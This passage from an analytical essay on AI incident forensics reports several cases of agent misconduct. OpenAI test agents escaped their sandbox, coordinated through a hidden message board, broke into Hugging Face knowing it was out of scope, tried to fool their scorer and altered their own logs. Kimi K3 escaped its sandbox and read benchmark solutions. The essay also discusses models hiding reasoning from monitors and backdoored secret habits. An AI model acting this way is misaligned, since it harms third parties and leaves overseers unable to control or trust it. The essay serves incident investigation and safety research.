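All these experiments require the investigator to recreate the situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists a full transcript and a copy of the file system as the minimum needed. These may not be enough if the agent used live websites or databases. A language model can simulate the replies from these sources, as in Järviniemi and colleagues' work, but this makes the setting less realistic. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a research agenda for investigating incidents, cites work that treats the randomness of models' decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction.

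Rare behaviour also takes many runs to reproduce. If an agent misbehaves in 13% of runs, as Kimi did, 22 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. At a rate of 1%, the same chance takes 299 runs, and at 0.1% it takes nearly 3,000. Measuring whether a change reduces the rate takes many more. If a pipeline has failed once in a year, the investigator may have to look for settings that make the behaviour more common, and then show that its cause is still the same.

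### How far to trust visible reasoning

Reading the reasoning is the first step of the protocol, and Järviniemi and colleagues say it was crucial to understanding their incident. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By December, however, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

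The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without visible working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among tested models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests of this ability used only explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

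The trend will probably continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. They describe measures of these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

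In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found that monitors reading a model's reasoning can miss what the model is doing, even when it has to write out that reasoning to solve the task. They distinguished four levels at which reasoning can be necessary and demonstrated failures at the lowest three on hard prediction tasks.

Losing readable reasoning would harm forensics more than monitoring. A monitor can look for a known problem, such as an agent planning to disable a safeguard, but an investigator often doesn't know what to look for. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that even a perfect source of yes-or-no answers would not be enough, because the investigator needs the reasoning to think of the right questions. For example, probably nobody would have asked whether Claude Opus 4.5 had interpreted the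 planted claims in its search results as an attack.

For now, visible reasoning is useful for forming hypotheses but is a poor basis for clearing an agent. If R writes that the figure is missing and saves 50 anyway, that can count as evidence against R, but if R doesn't mention the figure, the investigator learns very little.

### Training a copy to disclose

If a model hides its motives, researchers may be able to question a copy that is worse at hiding them. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (October 2026) tested this on 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had given each version a secret habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to admit this.

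Prasanna and colleagues collected each version's answers to ordinary chat requests. They then trained the original Llama model to imitate those answers, including the probabilities that the secretive version gave to alternative words. Finally, they asked the secretive model and the copy the same 50 questions, with three different system prompts:

| System prompt | Secretive model admits its habit | Copy admits it |
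|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4% | 16% |
| Encourages honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Asks directly about hidden behaviour | 22% | 65% |

The copies' figures are the highest rates reached at any point in training. Some copies became more open and then more secretive, perhaps because they learned the habit faster than they learned to hide it. Removing obvious examples of the habit from the training data made no significant difference, so the result did not depend on copying them. Copies of a model with no secret rarely confessed to one. For 12 of the 14 habits, the false confession rate was at most 1.5% even under the most direct prompt, but it reached 16.5% for the other two.

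The method worked poorly when the copy was a different, smaller Llama model. Under the direct prompt, these copies admitted their habits in 18% of answers, less often than the secretive models themselves. The method also worked poorly when a different training method had taught the original model to keep its secret. Those models hardly ever confessed, and their copies did so in only 7% of answers. Perhaps the second training method left the models less aware of their own habits, so there was less knowledge to transfer.

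These models also had simple, implanted secrets and did not produce written reasoning before answering. They could hide their habits without recognising a test, whereas a capable misaligned agent might need to recognise one. The experiment therefore does not show that the method would work on such an agent. The method also requires access to an earlier version of the same model, so the developer of R's underlying model could try it, but a company that only rents the model could not. If the copy admitted to a habit of understating sales, the investigator would still have to show that this habit, rather than a misread column, produced the 50 in the failed run.

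## July to November 2026: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators could read much of what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another, so the case shows how far investigators can trace the causes of a real failure involving hundreds of agents.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 security tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve secret data as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. But about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork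 and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. A second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day. It describes what the three found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research.

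The agents formed a pipeline that nobody had designed by finding a connection that OpenAI did not know it had left open. The connection was much like an accidental bridge between two parts of a circuit, which Reiter's method cannot handle. An investigator who listed the components from OpenAI's design would have listed thousands of separate agents but missed the message board.

### Impossible tasks and weak barriers

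There is good evidence of an environment failure. OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever answered correctly. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Part of this difference may come from agents spending more time on a task rather than from the task being impossible. Agents probably work longer on tasks they can't finish, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board. A task that was never solved is also not necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. That would be at least 269 tasks, more than the number unsolved. OpenAI did not check how agents obtained their answers, so agents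 may have reached correct answers to some of these tasks by another route.

The barriers around the agents also failed. The agents noticed one another through a shared software service and used previously unknown vulnerabilities in it to reach the internet, where they found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed.

### What the agents knew

None of this explains why the agents used the way out. They had been told to exploit only the specified weakness and that other approaches would fail. In their reasoning, many recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond the task. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that the attack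 was an intended part of the task.

A few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out. Another found that it could send email from a hijacked system and asked the board whether it should write to a dataset's owner, but dropped the idea when a different agent vetoed it as social engineering. So the agents could recognise an ethical limit and act on it, but they rarely did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, and a search of all the transcripts found no agent that tried to alert a human.

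This is misalignment even in the narrow sense, because the agents acted against what OpenAI intended and their reasoning shows that they knew it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates agent incidents on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and on what it did to avoid detection. The Hugging Face agents would rate highly on the first scale. Their rating on the second is less clear, because they worked hard to deceive the program that would score them, but both investigations found little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

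The agents' motive is also uncertain. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues say the agents already knew how to generate the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour supports this view. It identified the main motive as learning about the scorer for about 60 of them, and getting solutions or other agents' records for about 30. But the two motives were often hard to separate. A simple desire for a high score also does not explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group.

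OpenAI found a plausible origin for this behaviour in training. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing it, obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI also found that, over the training runs behind the research model, cheating and probing of forbidden infrastructure became more common, and unauthorised messages between agents became more serious.

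The second example began as an environment failure, because the task could not be done as written. Training rewarded the agent's workaround, and over a series of such failures this may have created a disposition that the model carried into new situations. An investigator who looked only at July would correctly classify the disposition as misalignment, but might not think to check the training data for broken tasks.

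### Does incapacity explain anything?

Incapacity may explain why agents failed at tasks that were hard but possible, but not why they were willing to break into another company, which took considerable skill.

A false belief may help to explain why the agents went from cheating on a test to attacking a third party. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had generated. One could call this incapacity, because the agents lacked knowledge, or an environment failure, because nobody had told them how the scorer worked and the paper made their guess reasonable. Either way, the belief explains the form the cheating took but not the decision to cheat.

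### Taking away one cause at a time

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. If all three were necessary, removing any one should have prevented the break-in. The published evidence suggests the following about each cause.

| Change | Would it have prevented the break-in? |
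|---|---|
| OpenAI removes the impossible tasks | Probably. The agent that started the main board had one, but agents also discussed a few tasks that models had solved |
| The models refuse to act out of scope | Yes, if nearly every agent refuses |
| The agents cannot reach the internet | Yes, but they would probably still have tried to cheat |
| The agents cannot communicate | Probably. A few agents made the main discoveries, but they built on requests and findings from others |
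| The agents know how the scorer works | Possibly. Most of them also hoped to find solutions or records of other runs |
| OpenAI does not resume the tests on 7 July | Yes, but a later test might have ended in the same way |

These answers are judgements, because nobody has rerun the incident with one cause removed. If they are roughly right, the impossible tasks and the models were both causes, like the match and the lightning in the forest fire that needed both. The attack would not have happened without the impossible tasks, but that doesn't clear the models, because the same argument would clear the tasks.

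A repair that OpenAI made before the attack comes close to a real test. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the shared service. It closed the weakness they had used, removed a shared password and rebuilt the service, which also erased the old message board. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again and set up a new board.

So closing one gap does not by itself remove the underlying cause, which is that the agents can reach the internet. This was not a clean experiment, because the research model had done some training while the earlier board and internet access existed. But it suggests that when capable agents are looking for a way out, an investigator should not treat the particular weakness the agents used as the root cause.

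### A hundredfold drop

OpenAI has run one experiment that changes the agents' situation. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products than with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

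This is evidence that the agents' surroundings strongly affected their behaviour. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security writer Bruce Schneier similarly argues that the harness, the software around a model, determines what the model does.

The result leaves open whether the models were misaligned or only the set-up was at fault. The product prompts encourage a model to stay within bounds, but the agents in July already knew that they were out of bounds. If a model respects a limit only after an extra reminder, the reminder makes it safer but doesn't explain why it was needed. The experiment also changed the prompt and the software together, so it can't show which change made the difference.

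There are further reasons for caution. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and identifies the product as ChatGPT in one place and as Codex, its coding agent, in another. It doesn't give the original rate or name the model it tested. It had withdrawn the main research model from use after the incident, so the result may not apply to the model behind most of the attack.

Even a hundredfold drop in the rate may not prevent a compromise in a test of this size. If 1% of agents would compromise infrastructure under the simple set-up and 0.01% under the product set-up, the expected number among 20,000 independent agents falls from 200 to two, but there is still an 86% chance that at least one will do it. If that agent can then tell the others how, as happened in July, the rate for isolated agents is a poor guide to the damage.

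### "Rogue" agents and company decisions

Some critics think that this whole discussion starts in the wrong place. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators should begin with what the company decided, because talk of rogue agents helps it to present the incident as new and unforeseeable. They point to several occasions when OpenAI could have stopped:

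- On 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents but advised that the test could continue.
- On 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over the shared service, OpenAI resumed the tests.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for incidents had not realised that the agents were communicating, although the staff who handled the June alert had seen the board. This was a failure to share information between people, which traces of the agents' behaviour would not show.

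The article mistakenly says that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board that staff found in June. Those figures describe the new board that agents set up on 8 July. The mistake makes the June decision to let the test continue look worse, because the staff who made it had not seen activity on that scale.

Nguyen and colleagues are right that these decisions matter, and changing any one of them might have prevented the attack. But they also say that a model's outputs do not reflect any knowledge or intent of its own, and their case against the company does not depend on this claim. OpenAI chose the training that rewarded shortcuts, so a finding of misalignment would not excuse its decisions. A company that ignored the agents' behaviour could improve its alert procedures while continuing to train models that cheat.

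By November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries into who was responsible.

### What the investigators could not see

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. They estimate that these records cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July. This is very good coverage of the agents that took part, but OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the board. Estimating how often an impossible task leads to misconduct would require a matching sample of agents that received impossible tasks and never used the board.

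At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, are also inaccurate because agents altered parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler changes. Letting an agent write to its own log creates the same problem as the unreliable logger in the earlier sales example, except that the agent has a reason to make the log inaccurate.

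Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, including inventing differences between two sets of data, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues say that they did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but might not have noticed if it had. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that this method would fail completely if models were scheming together. Having a different company's model repeat part of the analysis would be a useful check but would not fully answer the objection.

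OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited the investigators to 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how it trained the main model. The investigators state that nothing else important to their conclusions is missing, except where they say otherwise. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence that training rewarded shortcuts comes only from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions as clear, but outsiders cannot check the wording.

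The most serious limitation for attribution is that the investigators could not run the main model. They could read the reasons agents gave for joining, but could not remove a motive and see whether the agents still joined, as investigators did with Kimi K2.5 and the funding email. The evidence about why agents went ahead is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they knew they were out of scope, which is strong even without such experiments.

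### The dispute over Kimi K3

A smaller case in August led to open disagreement about attribution. Frontier Security, an American start-up, was using software from the UK's AISI to test the defensive skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), a configuration error had left internet access open. Kimi found the connection, downloaded the benchmark's public files and read the solutions, but did not attack anyone.

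Frontier acknowledged the leak but put much of the blame on the model. Its chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Wired that Kimi's use of the loophole suggested a lack of internal guardrails, as eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports. According to *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026), AISI replied that the tester's configuration, not a flaw in the software, had allowed the access. Frontier said it had used what it understood to be the default settings. Callahan's article appeared on a news site that seems to use AI writers, so the details of AISI's position are less certain than the rest.

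AISI and Frontier are mostly addressing different questions, so both may be right. AISI's reply explains how Kimi could reach the internet, and Frontier's criticism concerns what Kimi did once it could. After a Meta model attacked an outside company during a test, a Meta spokesperson similarly blamed a testing firm's misconfiguration for the model's internet access, in a statement that Simon Willison reproduces on his blog. The misconfiguration explains the access but not the attack. Accidental internet access cannot explain any part of UK AISI's own July incident, in which Mythos 5 targeted real people, because UK AISI had allowed access on purpose.

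Still, the case for misalignment is weaker for Kimi than for OpenAI's agents. The published accounts do not show that Kimi knew it was breaking a rule. If its instructions did not mention outside sources and the internet was available, it might have treated looking up the answer as allowed. Frontier's claim that Kimi lacks guardrails other models have is also doubtful. Frontier itself warned that other models with similar access would probably find the same shortcut, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat on its security evaluations at least sometimes.

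Anyone can download Kimi K3, unlike OpenAI's research model, so researchers could settle much of this by experiment. They could leave internet access on and vary only whether the instructions forbid outside sources. If Kimi stops looking up answers when the instructions forbid it, unclear instructions were probably the main problem. If it continues and the rule appears in its reasoning, that is misalignment. Running the same test on other models would show whether Kimi is unusual.

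### What investigators should be given

By 2025, Ezell and colleagues had already listed the records that would help incident investigators separate three kinds of cause: the system's design and training, the context in which it worked, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Besides full activity logs, they ask developers to keep a history of changes to each model and its surrounding software, and a record of each tool's state before, during and after an agent used it. They also ask for the exact model version and settings, so that investigators can reconstruct a run, and for secure access to the model itself when an incident is serious enough.

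METR published its own proposals soon after the break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to examine both what the agents did and how their motives arose. This would require searching the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, retraining without parts of that data to see what changes.

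The Hugging Face investigation met some of these requests:

| Request | What Wijk and colleagues received |
|---|---|
| Transcripts with the agents' reasoning | About 1,300, after two return visits |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Access to system records | Datasets that OpenAI supplied on request, but no direct access |
| The models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
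| Evidence from training | Outside the agreed scope |

The missing items are the ones most likely to show why the agents were willing to attack. OpenAI had good security reasons to restrict access to the main model, but it could have let investigators test the model in a sealed system with simulated tools, or run the investigators' tests there itself.

Both proposals focus on the agents and the technology around them. To answer Nguyen and colleagues' questions, investigators would also need the alert from 27 June and the messages in which staff decided the test could continue. They would also need to know who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person knew about the message board.
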